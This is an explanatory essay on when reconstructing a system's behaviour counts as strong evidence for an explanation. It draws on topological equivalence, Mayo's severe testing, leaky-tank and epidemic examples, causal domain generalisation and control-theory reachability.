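Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, use the standard definition of when two systems behave in the same way. Let $\Phi_t(x_0)$ be the state that one system reaches at time $t$ from the starting state $x_0$, and let $\Psi$ do the same for the other. The systems are *topologically equivalent* if some map $h$ between their state spaces satisfies

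$$h\big(\Phi_t(x_0)\big)=\Psi_{\tau}\big(h(x_0)\big),\qquad \frac{d\tau}{dt}>0$$

for every starting state. The map must pair the states one to one and be continuous in both directions. The second system's clock, $\tau$, may run faster or slower than the first's, but never backward. In other words, one can stretch or squeeze a picture of all the paths in one system into a picture of the paths in the other, without tearing it and with every arrow still pointing forward along its path. Resting points must land on resting points and closed loops on closed loops.

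With $b=-2$, the dips are at $-4.47$ and $4.47$, but stretching the picture for $b=-1$ still produces this one. With $b=1$, there is only one resting point, whereas $b=-1$ has three, one in each dip and one on top of the hump. No one-to-one map can send three points to one, so the systems with $b=-1$ and $b=1$ are not equivalent. Trede and colleagues call a model's generalisation *topological* when it extends to regimes that are not equivalent to any in its training data. A model trained only on $b=-1$ would need topological generalisation to predict $b=1$, but not $b=-2$.

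### Where the two senses disagree

Listing the phases of a single curve does not establish topological equivalence, which is a relation between systems. To judge whether an epidemic curve shows a new regime, one must first specify which system produced it and how that system would behave if its inputs were held at given values.

A second wave of infections, for example, adds new phases but doesn't require a bifurcation. Suppose that people slowly lose their immunity, and that each carrier would infect 2.5 others if nobody were immune. Once 30 per cent of people are immune, heavy testing cuts that number to 1.2. Each carrier then infects about 0.84 others (1.2 × 0.7), and infections fall. When testing drops again, each carrier infects about 1.75 others (2.5 × 0.7), and a second wave begins. In a model like this, the bifurcation occurs when the number of infections per carrier in a population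 without immunity crosses 1, the threshold above which the disease persists instead of dying out. Here that number never falls below 1.2, so the second wave comes without a bifurcation.

Friction gives a simpler example. With the settings Göring and colleagues use for the Duffing system, the ball swings back and forth in its dip before coming to rest. With eight times as much friction, it creeps to the bottom without swinging. One curve oscillates and the other doesn't, but the two systems are topologically equivalent.

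A bifurcation can also be invisible in a short record. A ball released near the middle eventually moves to one of two very shallow dips if $b$ is $-0.001$, but returns to the middle if $b$ is $0.001$. Göring and colleagues generated trajectories 40 time units long. In that time, a ball released 0.01 from the middle would move about 8 per cent further out in the first case and about 7 per cent closer in the second. A little measurement noise would hide this difference, even though the long-run outcomes differ in kind.

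The strict definition also has awkward cases. The two dips in the Duffing system are mirror images, so behaviour in one basin is equivalent to behaviour in the other, but Göring and colleagues treat each basin as a separate domain. This is sensible for testing explanations, because records from the left dip contain no visit to the right one. In the Selkov model, another of Trede and colleagues' examples, steadily changing one parameter turns rest into a lasting oscillation and then back into rest. The two resting regimes are the same kind of behaviour, although their parameter values are far apart.

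### A scale from new noise to a new regime

Neither sense covers every case, so it is more useful to grade a target by its most unfamiliar feature. The grades below run from least to most unfamiliar relative to all the fitted outputs.

| What is new | Example for an epidemic |
|---|---|
| Noise | The same wave with different day-to-day scatter |
| Size | The same wave, twice as high |
| Timing | The same wave, a month later |
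| Order of phases | One wave, when the fitted output had two |
| A phase never seen | A long plateau, when the fitted output only rose and fell |
| A regime | A disease that persists, when it always died out before |

A new regime here means an attractor that the fitted outputs never approached, whether in another basin or beyond a bifurcation. The scale ranks kinds of novelty, and an output with a higher grade is not always harder to explain. For example, an epidemic ten times larger than the fitted one is new only in size, but it may infect most of the susceptible people, so rules that worked for a small outbreak may fail.

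The late-peak target's order of phases is only barely new. Its phases are probably growth, peak, post-peak and decline, which is the fitted list without its last two items. Each phase still follows the same one as before, and the most noticeable difference is the late start.

The grade of the late-resurgence target depends on how one describes its mild growth and slight dip. If they count as a small peak and a decline, its phases come in the same order as the fitted output's, and only their size and timing are new. If the first rise is too small to count as a peak, the curve goes straight from growth to decline, which the fitted output never does, so the order is new. The lower grade seems more natural, because a rise followed by a fall does have a highest point. The target that Biswas and colleagues could not map directly to their rules may therefore be the less novel of the two.

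The long quiet period at the start of both targets is better treated as a late start than as a new phase, so it does not justify a higher grade. It has no phase name, but neither do the first two weeks of the fitted output. There is also no evidence that either target shows a new regime, since a hundred days of infections do not reveal where the epidemic would eventually settle.

### Measuring agreement

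Mean squared error can penalize a late peak heavily. Suppose the target is an outbreak with 100 infections a day for ten days and none on the other ninety. A reconstruction with the same outbreak ten days late has a mean squared error of 2,000, while one with no outbreak has an error of 1,000. If the outbreak is only five days late, the error is also 1,000.

Sterman recommends splitting the error into three parts to see where it comes from:

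$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(S_t-A_t)^2=(\bar S-\bar A)^2+(s_S-s_A)^2+2(1-r)\,s_S\,s_A$$

Here $S$ is the simulated curve and $A$ the actual one, $\bar S$ and $\bar A$ are their averages, $s_S$ and $s_A$ their standard deviations, and $r$ the correlation between them. The parts measure the difference in average level, the difference in variation, and the failure of the curves to rise and fall together. For the outbreak that comes ten days late, all 2,000 comes from the last part. For the missing outbreak, 100 comes from the difference in average level and 900 from the difference in variation.

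Sterman applied this to a model of the US economy and its energy use. The model's error for private investment was 11.7 per cent, and nearly 90 per cent of the squared error was in the last part, because real investment fluctuated with the business cycle around the simulated trend. Sterman considered this error harmless because the model left out the business cycle on purpose. A late peak in a reconstruction is more serious, because it may mean that the explanation has the wrong delay. The split also can't be used to distinguish a late peak from random noise, since the error from either can fall in the last part. Barlas's procedure for steady oscillations checks for a time lag separately, by shifting one curve against the other to find where they match best.

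Chaos makes the mean squared error even less useful, because tiny differences grow exponentially. In the Lorenz model of atmospheric convection, at its usual settings, a difference of one millionth grows to about 1 in roughly 15 time units. After that, even a perfect model started from a slightly wrong state no longer tracks the real system. Its average and standard deviation are still correct, but its correlation with the real system is near zero, so by Sterman's formula its error is about $2s_A^2$, twice that of a flat line at the average. Göring and colleagues add that the mean squared error doesn't measure long-run behaviour and may not show that a model has missed an attractor.

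They propose two replacements. The *statistical error* compares how much time the real system and the model spend in each part of the state space. For a region $B$, the share of time that a trajectory $x(s)$ spends there is

$$\mu(B)=\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \mathbf{1}_B\big(x(s)\big)\,ds$$

where $\mathbf{1}_B$ is 1 when the state is in $B$ and 0 otherwise. If one thinks of these shares as piles of sand, the distance between two trajectories is the average distance one would have to move the sand to turn one set of piles into the other. Since this is hard to compute in many dimensions, Göring and colleagues project the states onto a line, compute the distance there, and average over 1,000 random directions. They then average over a grid of starting states. If the real ball comes to rest in the right dip and the model's ball in the left one, the long-run distance is about 4.0. If both come to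 rest in the right dip at slightly different times, it is close to zero.

The *topological error* is the share of starting states from which the model produces the wrong kind of behaviour. It uses Lyapunov exponents, which are positive when nearby trajectories separate and negative when they come together, with the size giving the rate. A resting point that attracts from every direction has only negative exponents, while chaos has at least one positive exponent. The model passes from a given starting state if all the exponents have the correct signs, the largest is within 25 per cent of its true value, and the model's attractor is close enough to the real one. A model of the Duffing system with only the right-hand dip would fail from every starting state in the left-hand basin, so its error would be about 0.5 on an evenly spaced grid.

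Göring and colleagues present these conditions as a weaker substitute for topological equivalence, which is hard to check directly, but in some cases the conditions are stricter. The system with $b=-2$ is topologically equivalent to the original, but it would fail the conditions because its dips are in the wrong places. This is useful in practice because a tester usually wants the model to reproduce the locations too.

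Neither measure suits a short epidemic. The statistical error does not depend on the order of events, so if computed from the daily counts, it would be zero for both the outbreak that comes ten days late and an epidemic that ran backward. The topological error measures only long-run behavior, so if the disease always dies out, a reconstruction that misses the second wave can still pass. For the two ruleXplain targets, a better test would compare the lists of phases first and then the date and height of each peak.

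## Why success on different behaviour is stronger evidence

A reconstruction that succeeds on behaviour unlike the fitted outputs is usually better evidence than one that succeeds on similar behaviour, because a false explanation would be more likely to fail. The argument runs like this:

1. A success supports an explanation to the degree that the explanation would probably have failed if it were false.
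2. People amend or drop explanations that don't match the fitted outputs, so a false explanation that reaches the test usually works on the fitted behaviour.
3. It will then usually work on similar behaviour too, because a similar target calls for similar inputs.
4. On different behaviour, the implied inputs depend more on claims that the fitted outputs never checked. If those claims are wrong, the reconstruction will probably fail.
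5. So a success on different behaviour is stronger evidence that the explanation is sound.

Philosophers have mostly debated what makes a test demanding. False explanations sometimes succeed on new behaviour, depending on the system and the explanation.

### Severe tests

Mayo's *Severe Testing* (2025) sets two conditions for data to support a hypothesis. The hypothesis must agree with the data, and it would very probably have agreed less well if it were false. A test that meets the second condition is *severe*. Severity measures how thoroughly someone has looked for errors in a hypothesis, not how probable the hypothesis is.

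Suppose a sound explanation passes a reconstruction test nine times in ten, and occasionally fails because the generator produces poor numbers. If a false explanation would pass eight times in ten on a similar target, success there is only weak evidence that the explanation is sound. If a false explanation would pass only one time in ten on a different target, success there is nine times as likely with a sound explanation as with a false one.

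These chances must describe the whole procedure. If the tester makes twenty independent attempts and keeps the best, a false explanation with a one in ten chance of passing each attempt will pass 88 per cent of the time. Mayo criticises Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses, partly because they do not account for this kind of selection.

Mayo also objects that a hypothesis can fit the data better than one rival and still be badly tested. A single white swan refutes the claim that all swans are black and agrees with the claim that 90 per cent are white, but it does little to rule out the claim that only 30 per cent are white. The comparison with falsified rules in the ruleXplain study has the same weakness, because it tested the extracted rules against only one rival.

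### A ramp and an oscillation

A water tank shows how much the choice of target matters. The tank loses a tenth of its contents each day. If $u$ is the inflow in litres per day and $x$ is the volume in the tank, then

$$x' = u - 0.1x$$

where $x'$ is the rate at which the volume changes. The inflow is the input and the volume is the output. A rival explanation holds that the output is ten times the input of ten days earlier, $x(t)=10\,u(t-10)$. This is false, since the water raises the level as soon as it arrives.

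Suppose that all the fitted outputs come from steady ramps, in which the inflow rises by the same amount each day, $u=a+bt$. Once the effect of the starting volume has died away, the volume is

$$x(t)=10a+10bt-100b=10\,\big[a+b(t-10)\big]=10\,u(t-10)$$

If, for example, the inflow starts at 10 litres and rises by 0.1 litres a day, it reaches 14 litres on day 40 and 15 litres on day 50. The volume on day 50 is then very close to 140 litres, which is ten times the inflow of day 40, as the rival predicts.

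Testing on a new ramp can't distinguish between the two explanations. For the target $100+3t$, the true equation gives the input $x'+0.1x=13+0.3t$. The rival takes the target's value ten days later and divides it by ten, which also gives $13+0.3t$. The rival's input therefore makes the tank reproduce the target, and the same would happen on any other steady ramp.

Now let the target be an oscillation with a period of twenty days, $100+20\sin(2\pi t/20)$. Ten days is half a period, so the rival implies the input

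$$10-2\sin(2\pi t/20)$$

The tank smooths out quick changes, and this input makes the volume swing by only about 6 litres either side of 100, instead of 20. The peaks also come about six days early, putting the output about 108 degrees out of phase with the target. The root-mean-square error is about 16.0 litres. A constant inflow of 10 litres would hold the volume at 100 and give an error of 14.1, so a generator would get closer to the target by ignoring the rival explanation. The inflow implied by the true equation swings by about 6.6 litres either side of 10, more than three times as much as the rival's, and reproduces the target exactly.

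The reason is visible if one expands the rival's input as a series:

$$\frac{x(t+10)}{10}=0.1x+x'+5x''+\dots$$

The correct input is $0.1x+x'$. The remaining terms depend on how sharply the target curve bends, and a straight ramp doesn't bend at all. A slow oscillation bends only a little, so the rival nearly passes:

| Target | Swing the rival produces (target: 20) | Rival's root-mean-square error |
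|---|---|---|
| New steady ramp | – | 0 |
| Oscillation, period 200 days | 19.1 | 0.7 |
| Oscillation, period 60 days | 13.8 | 5.2 |
| Oscillation, period 20 days | 6.1 | 16.0 |

The ramps only rose, so the order of phases is equally new in all three oscillations. But only the faster ones are severe tests. A tester who chose the 200-day oscillation and allowed an error of 1 litre would pass the false explanation, so a new order of phases doesn't guarantee a severe test. It is better to work out which inputs the plausible rivals imply and choose a target on which they disagree. A severe test also doesn't require a new regime. The tank settles at a single volume at any constant inflow, so none of these targets involves a bifurcation or a second attractor.

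Even the 20-day oscillation leaves some errors undetected, because the correct inflow stays between 3.4 and 16.6 litres. An explanation would also pass if it was right in that range but included a false rule that any inflow above 20 litres runs off without entering the tank.

In psychology, Cipresso (2026) similarly argues in *Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled Perturbations* that a model of a person's behaviour should match the person's responses to new disturbances, such as a sudden change of rules in a task. The choice of disturbances determines how much an experimenter can learn.

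### Data that built the explanation

Evidence is *use-novel* for a theory if nobody used it to build the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes John Worrall's account of why this matters. A theory's core idea often leaves some numbers open. For instance, the wave theory of light doesn't by itself specify the wavelength of light from a sodium lamp. A physicist can calculate it from the bright and dark bands the light makes after passing through two slits. The bands then support a particular wavelength if light is a wave, but they don't support the wave theory itself.

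The ramps give the same conditional support. If we assume a leaky tank, $x'=\alpha u-\beta x$, a single steady ramp is enough to show that $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$. If we assume a fixed delay, the same ramp shows that the delay is ten days and the multiplier is ten. The ramp can't show which assumption is true. The 20-day oscillation can, because the ramp has already fixed the parameters of both explanations. In *Objectivity in Confirmation*, Votsis quotes Worrall's complaint that one can build any core idea into a system with the right consequences.

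Data used to build a hypothesis can also be good evidence for it. Mayo (2014) calls a hypothesis *use-constructed* if someone builds it to fit certain data and then cites the same data as evidence for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Mayo's example of a teacher who works out a class's average test score from the list of scores. The list is excellent evidence for that average, because a false average would not have matched. Similarly, somebody who had seen the tank and its drain could measure the leak reliably from a ramp. The danger is a search that would have turned up something whether or not it was true. Mayo's example is a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, and reported the strong correlations. In ruleXplain, every phase of the epidemic curve follows some pair of testing trends, so the language model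 could always find a pair to put in a rule.

Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, locate the danger in *overfitting*, which means matching the random noise in the data as well as the pattern. They imagine two scientists. Annie has all the data before proposing a theory, while Penny sees only the first part and then predicts the rest. Penny's success is a sign that her theory did not overfit the first part. But if both theories are known, one can check for overfitting directly, with a score that rewards close fit and subtracts a penalty $k$ for the number of adjustable quantities:

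$$\log \Pr(\text{data}\mid\text{best-fitting version})-k$$

Who predicted what then makes no further difference.

Overfitting explains why an unseen target is a better test than a fitted one, but not why a different target is a better test than a similar one. The leaky tank and the ten-day delay each have two adjustable numbers and fit the ramps equally well, so they get the same score. A second ramp with fresh noise would expose an explanation that had matched the noise in the first, but not the delay, which has the wrong form.

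Mario Alai's idea of *functional novelty*, which the Stanford entry also describes, comes closer to what a reconstruction test needs. Evidence is functionally novel if the theory could have been built without it, it was improbable beforehand, and it differs in kind from the data used to build the theory. The last two conditions are matters of degree.

*An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* (Dellsén, 2025) disputes the usual preference for predictions. According to the Stanford entry, Dellsén argues that data collected before a theory existed are less likely to have been manipulated in its favour. In a reconstruction test, a tester who already has the explanation may choose a target that suits it, as happened with ruleXplain's late-peak target. To avoid this, someone who hasn't seen the explanation could choose the target.

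### From one basin to another

Small changes to the tank's inflow could at least refute the delay explanation. In a system with several basins, however, an explanation can be perfect for every starting state in one basin and wrong throughout another. Göring and colleagues prove two theorems about when a model fitted to one basin must also be right elsewhere.

The first theorem covers models with a known form. The modeller supplies a *library* of candidate terms, such as $x$, $y$ and $x^3$, and a program finds how much of each term the equation of motion contains. If the library includes the right terms, one suitable trajectory from one basin is enough to fix the behaviour in every basin. In the Duffing system, the ball on a track with two dips, each moment of a trajectory gives an equation for the unknown coefficients:

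$$\dot{y}=c_1y+c_2x+c_3x^3$$

Three moments are usually enough to solve for $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$. The same coefficients apply on the other side of the hump, so we can work out the left-hand dip from the motion of a ball that only rolls in the right-hand one.

A trajectory is unsuitable if it obeys an algebraic equation that makes different combinations of terms equal. On the circle $x^2+y^2=1$, for example, $x$ and $x^3+xy^2$ are equal at every point, so no amount of data from the circle can show how much of each the true equation contains. Göring and colleagues give an example with two closed loops. The program finds the right equation from a trajectory that includes the inner loop, but a wrong one from the outer loop, which obeys an algebraic equation.

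The second theorem covers models whose form is not fixed in advance, such as large neural networks. For a system with several basins, infinitely many smooth models have zero error in the basins that supplied the data and at least a fixed amount of error elsewhere. The theorem excludes unseen regions that, roughly speaking, a single trajectory can travel throughout. Suppose we take the correct model of the Duffing system and change the forces only inside the left-hand basin. A ball that starts in the right-hand basin never enters the left-hand one, so its motion is unchanged. More data from the right-hand basin, however precise, therefore cannot distinguish the altered model from the correct one.

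This supports the claim that different behaviour tests parts of an explanation that fitting the original outputs left untested. But the existence of infinitely many bad models doesn't show how often people or programs would end up with one, which depends on how they choose among the models that fit.

Göring and colleagues therefore trained three widely used types of model on four trajectories from one basin of the Duffing system, 50 times for each type. The models followed the training trajectories closely, but none of the three types properly reproduced the other basin. Adding more data from the first basin did not help, but training on data from both basins quickly did. The library method found both basins if its library contained the cubic term, but without that term it was accurate only near the data, at best.

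In another experiment, they took 20 models that already described both basins well and retrained each one 20 times on data from a single basin. The error in that basin hardly changed, but the error in the other rose about twentyfold. Only a test in the other basin could therefore detect that the models had become far worse overall.

The paper attributes the failure partly to training. Networks usually start with a single resting state, and training has to create any others. The settings that describe both basins are also not a stable stopping point for training, and removing data from one basin gives the model more directions in which to drift away from them without increasing its training error. A person or a language model writing rules in words doesn't learn this way, so the twentyfold figure can't be applied to written explanations. The theorem's basic problem still applies, because records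 from one basin can't rule out different behaviour in another.

These were forward tests, in which a model started from states in the unseen basin. In a reconstruction test, the target behaviour could be a ball crossing the hump and coming to rest in the left-hand dip after the pushing stops. Under a model with no left-hand dip, no inputs would produce that behaviour.

### Across a tipping point

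A new regime can also lie beyond a bifurcation, or *tipping point*. Trede and colleagues built models that predicted behaviour past such a point without any data from beyond it. They trained each model on several versions of the same system, which differed in one control parameter. All versions share the model's weights, but each has a few learned numbers, called features, that adjust those weights. To predict an unseen version, they worked out how the features changed with the control parameter and continued the trend.

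In the Lorenz model of convection, the researchers trained on parameter values for which the system comes to rest in one of two states, then tested on values above about 24.74, where it becomes chaotic. Ordinary models of this type failed at the transition. Models trained to let the parameter affect only a few connections reproduced the chaotic behaviour far beyond the training range. Both versions had performed about equally well within that range, so only the tests outside it showed which was better.

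The Selkov oscillator needed a different change. A control parameter can move a resting state and alter how quickly the system returns to it, and these effects can grow at different rates. In the Lorenz model, for example, the position grows with the square root of the parameter's distance from a critical value, while the local rates change in proportion to the parameter. A single feature can't match both trends, so Trede and colleagues used one for position and another for the rates. After training only on a resting regime, the models with these separate features predicted the start of a lasting oscillation and the later return to rest. Giving an ordinary model two features without assigning them separate roles did not produce the same result.

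These successes depend on assumptions about the system. The control parameter must enter the equations simply, typically as $f_0(x)+p\,f_1(x)$, where $p$ is the parameter and the functions $f_0$ and $f_1$ stay the same in every regime. It must also affect only a few of the system's interactions. Models that move forward in discrete time steps have a further error that grows with the square of the parameter, and the paper derives a limit beyond which one shouldn't trust the extrapolation. Many textbook systems, including the basic epidemic model, meet these assumptions, but real systems may not.

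The library method and the divided features both work because they build in something that the old and new regimes share. An explanation in words must do so too. "Infections fall when each carrier infects fewer than one other person" can be extended to a new regime, unlike "infections peaked in week eight". If the rule about carriers gives the right inputs for a kind of epidemic that nobody used to form it, that is evidence that the shared rule is real.

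### When the system itself changes

The new regime may follow different rules. For example, people may start to avoid each other once hospitals fill up, or a new variant may spread differently. An explanation could then be right about the fitted behaviour but fail on the target because the system has changed.

This objection weakens the evidence from a failure much more than the evidence from a success. A failure could mean that the explanation was always wrong or that it doesn't extend to the new conditions, while a success counts against both. The tester can narrow down the cause of a failure by repeating the test on behaviour close to the fitted outputs. If the explanation works there, it may be sound over a limited range.

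A fixed simulator can still contain different rules for different conditions. It might close the simulated schools whenever infections pass 1,000 a day, and no record of a small outbreak would show this. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (Baumgartner, Lei and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar case, in which the elasticity of moving objects matters only when they collide. The paper proves conditions under which a program can separate out such hidden quantities from recorded motion. If no trajectory crosses between certain regions of the state space, the guarantee holds only within each region. Someone who extends an explanation from one such region to another is therefore assuming that the same rules apply in both, and a reconstruction test could show that assumption to be false.

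### Do causal models transfer better?

If the argument is right, one might expect models based on causes to predict better under new conditions than models based on correlations alone. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and politics. Each task had data from several groups or settings, so a model could be trained on some and tested on another.

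In one task, a model had to predict whether a person had been diagnosed with diabetes, and the groups differed by race. Nastl and Hardt classed education, past smoking, sex and marital status as causes, and high blood pressure and high cholesterol as effects, because diabetes raises the risk of both. In all 16 tasks, models that used every available feature were more accurate than models that used only causes, both on familiar groups and on new ones. The causal models' accuracy also fell at least as much in the move to a new group. Adding effects of the outcome to the causes improved the predictions.

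Nastl and Hardt do not think this refutes the theory. A causal model has the best guaranteed performance if conditions may change drastically, the data include all the direct causes, and the causes keep acting the same way. They doubt that ordinary data sets meet these assumptions, and in their own artificial data the causal model performed best only after a strong change.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues reply in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) that the tasks were a poor test. Several features that Nastl and Hardt had classed as causes, such as race and place of birth in a task about income, were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most between groups. This suggests that some were not causes or that hidden factors interfered. Many of the non-causal features kept a stable relation to the outcome, so a model that used them had an advantage.

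The reply includes a small simulation in which the outcome is related to one causal feature and several non-causal ones. The model with all the features performs better when the non-causal relation stays the same in the test data, and the causal model performs better when that relation reverses. Salaudeen (2024) similarly concludes, in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, that a data set can test causal models only if the misleading correlations reverse or become much weaker in the new conditions.

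Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, make the role of large changes precise for linear models. Suppose that a researcher has several candidate models, each based on a different guess about which relations stay the same, and $n$ labelled examples from the new conditions. If there are $M$ candidates, the examples can reliably pick out the best one only if its error is lower than the others' by at least about

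$$\frac{\log M}{n}$$

If the difference is much smaller, no method can reliably use it. Large changes in the underlying causal relations produce large differences between the candidates, but small changes may produce differences too small to detect. The rival in the tank example fits the same pattern, with no error on a new ramp and a very large error on a fast oscillation.

The dispute therefore supports the argument, with a qualification. New conditions test a causal claim only if they break the correlations that could make its predictions succeed even if it were false. Those correlations may still hold in an unfamiliar group of people.

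Reconstruction also differs from these tasks because the tester sets the inputs, whereas Nastl and Hardt's models only predict from observed features. Someone who tried to produce diabetes in a simulated patient by raising blood pressure would fail if blood pressure had no effect on diabetes in the simulator, however well it predicted diabetes. A reconstruction test can therefore expose a purely correlational explanation even on fairly familiar behaviour.

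### Success without the right mechanism

A model with no explicit account of causes may also succeed on new behaviour. AIP's *AI may help predict previously unseen states in dynamical systems* (2021) describes how André Röhm and colleagues trained a reservoir computer, a type of neural network in which training adjusts only the output connections, on data from a single attractor of an extended Lorenz system. Without being given any equations, it correctly inferred the shape, type and location of the system's other attractors. This is compatible with the theorem of Göring and colleagues, which shows only that data from one basin can't guarantee such a result. Some reservoir computers failed to learn the right behaviour, and Röhm's group did not yet know why.

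False scientific theories have also made successful new predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre, and some of Kepler's early claims about the planets as examples. One reply is that a false theory may contain a true part that produced the success. Critics answer that some of the claims behind such successes were entirely false.

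How damaging this is depends on what the explanation is meant to cover. If it is only meant to predict what the output would be under given inputs, then a reservoir computer that does this correctly is sound in that sense, even if nobody can read a mechanism from its connections. If it is also meant to identify the parts that produce the output, reconstruction supports it less. For example, the volume of the leaky tank obeys the same equation as the charge on a capacitor that drains through a resistor. Someone who mistook a hidden tank for such a circuit would find the right input for every target, however unfamiliar, and still be wrong about the parts.

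## What else can make a reconstruction succeed or fail

A sound explanation can fail a reconstruction test because no permitted input could have produced the target, and a false one can pass because almost any input would have produced it or because the generator chose well without the explanation's help. To help separate these possibilities, let $U$ be all the permitted inputs, $R$ those that reproduce the target within the tolerance, and $S$ those that the explanation implies. The target is reachable if $R$ has any members, and the inputs have enough influence if $R$ is only a small part of $U$. One successful reconstruction shows that $S$ and $R$ overlap, but if the explanation is sound, all of $S$ should lie inside $R$.

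### Targets that no input can produce

Control theorists have studied reachable outputs since the 1960s. Mesarovic and Brockett (1965), in *The reproducibility of multivariable systems*, introduced *functional reproducibility*, the ability of a system to produce any desired output trajectory if it receives a suitable input. This differs from *controllability*, the ability to reach any desired state. A driver can bring a car to any position in an empty car park, but can't make it slide sideways on the way there. Kadam and Palanthandalam-Madapusi (2020), in *Trackability for Discrete-Time LTI Systems*, argue that engineers often overlook this gap, and they give a simple test for linear systems of the form

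$$x_{k+1}=Ax_k+Bu_k,\qquad y_k=Cx_k$$

Here $u_k$, $x_k$ and $y_k$ list the inputs, state variables and outputs at step $k$, and $A$, $B$ and $C$ are fixed matrices. If the inputs first affect the outputs after $L$ steps, the matrix $CA^{L-1}B$ gives the size of that first effect for each input and output. From step $L$ onward, the system can follow any target if and only if the rank of this matrix equals the number of outputs. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the inputs can push the outputs, so a system with more outputs than inputs can't follow every target. One of the paper's examples, with two inputs and three outputs, is controllable but can't follow three arbitrary targets at once. If we ignore the third output, it can follow any targets for the other two.

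A linear system with one output passes the test if any input affects that output at all. But the test assumes that the inputs can change at every step. In ruleXplain, the two testing rates change weekly and the infection count changes daily, so each week has two inputs and seven outputs. Thirty weekly rates can't match a hundred arbitrary daily counts, so no choice of rates would produce most hand-drawn curves.

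For an unreachable target $y^*$, Kadam and Palanthandalam-Madapusi find the closest reachable trajectory $\hat y$ and compute the index

$$\theta=\frac{\|\hat y\|}{\|y^*\|}$$

where the bars denote the square root of the sum of squares. The index is 1 for a reachable target and lower for any other. It can look reassuring when the match is poor. By Pythagoras's theorem, the smallest possible error is $\sqrt{1-\theta^2}$ times the size of the target, so an index of 0.9 still means an error of 44 per cent.

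Functional reproducibility also helps explain why reproducing an output is easier than recovering the true input. Datta notes in *Hankel-Matrix Approach to Invertibility of Linear Multivariable Systems* that functional reproducibility characterises systems with a *right inverse*, a second system that turns a desired output into an input that produces it. A *left inverse* takes an output that has already occurred and finds the input that caused it. A linear system with two inputs and one output can have a right inverse but not a left one, because different inputs give the same output, as with the two testing rates and the infection count.

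The theory extends to nonlinear systems. *Functional Reproducibility of Multivariable Nonlinear Systems* (1982) gives a condition under which some input will produce a given output, and constructs a right inverse that finds such an input. *Global Output Lifting and Surjectivity in Invertible Nonlinear MIMO Systems* (Liu, 2026) proves a broader result for systems with equal numbers of inputs and outputs. The method differentiates the output equations until they determine every input, then solves for the inputs. Liu assumes that this works in every state, and that the state can't grow without limit in a finite time while the output and its derivatives stay bounded. Under these assumptions, exactly one input produces each smooth target output that agrees with the system's starting state. If the target doesn't agree with the starting state, some input can still bring the output onto the target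 in an arbitrarily short time.

That last result shows how much these theorems depend on unlimited inputs. The leaky tank of the previous section follows $x'=u-0.1x$, where $u$ is the inflow in litres per day and $x$ is the volume in litres. If the tank holds 50 litres and the target starts at 100, catching up within an hour requires an inflow of about 1,200 litres a day. Kadam and Palanthandalam-Madapusi leave limits on the inputs outside their scope, but in practice a testing rate, for example, can't be negative or exceed 100 per cent.

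Suppose that the tap can add water to the tank but not remove it. With the tap closed, the volume falls by a tenth a day, so any target that falls faster is unreachable. To produce $100+A\sin(2\pi t/20)$, the inflow must be

$$u=10+0.1A\sin\frac{2\pi t}{20}+\frac{2\pi A}{20}\cos\frac{2\pi t}{20}$$

This averages 10 litres a day and swings by about $0.33A$ on either side, so it stays non-negative only if $A$ is at most about 30. If $A$ is 40, an exact reconstruction would at times have to draw out 3 litres a day, so failure to match this target exactly is not evidence for or against the explanation. The limit of 30 is specific to this smooth shape, and other shapes allow larger swings. If the tap runs at 20 litres a day for ten days and is then closed for ten, the inflow still averages 10 and the volume swings by about 46 litres, but the resulting curve has sharp corners.

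As a control, the tester searches directly, without using the explanation, for the permitted input whose output comes closest to the target. For the 40-litre oscillation, the best inflow follows the formula for most of the cycle, but the tap stays closed from about day 7 to day 15. The resulting output has a root-mean-square error of about 2.1 litres, so a tester who set a tolerance of 1 litre would reject even the true equation.

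Taking the inflow that the explanation implies and setting its impossible values to zero can give a poor reconstruction. With the true equation, this closes the tap for less than five days per cycle and leaves the tank too full, with an error of about 5.2 litres, more than twice the lowest possible.

Standard optimisation methods can find the best input for a linear system with simple limits. In a complicated simulator, a search may miss good inputs, so its failure doesn't prove that the target is unreachable. A tester can check the search on outputs that the simulator has already produced from permitted inputs, since these are known to be reachable. Test targets made in the same way are also reachable, provided that every other setting stays the same. The ruleXplain targets are not guaranteed to be reachable because the researchers also varied the infection rate.

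### Inputs that hardly matter

Suppose rain makes the tank's volume rise and fall by 20 litres every 20 days, and the tap can only supply between 9.8 and 10.2 litres a day. The target comes from a steady inflow of 10 litres a day. With the same rain and starting volume, every permitted inflow reproduces the target to within 2 litres. A reconstruction would therefore succeed with the true explanation, the false ten-day delay or no explanation at all, and its curve would look impressive because the rain gives it a large, well-timed oscillation.

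Something similar may have happened in ruleXplain, where the phases came at the right time even without rules. For the unseen targets, Biswas and colleagues could have separated the effects of testing and the infection rate with four simulator runs, one for each combination of testing rates (the target's or constant) and infection rate (the target's or the original). If the peak came late with constant testing and the target's infection rate, the infection rate would account for its timing. If the peak came late only with the target's testing rates, testing would account for it.

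A tester should run such a check separately for each feature of the curve. Testing might have little influence on the date of a peak but a large influence on its height. A successful reconstruction would then support what the rules imply about the peak's height but would not test what they imply about its date.

When the target comes from real records, nobody has a set of true inputs to combine in this way, but the tester can still try constant and random ones. If 60 of 100 random permitted inputs reproduce the target, one more success is weak evidence for the explanation that produced it. In a slow system, though, random testing rates that jump about from week to week largely average out, so they have nearly the same effect as constant testing. A better comparison uses inputs with the same kinds of trends as those under test, such as the generator's own inputs for other targets. If the testing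 rates it wrote for the late-resurgence target also reproduced the late peak, the differences between the two sets of rates would not have mattered.

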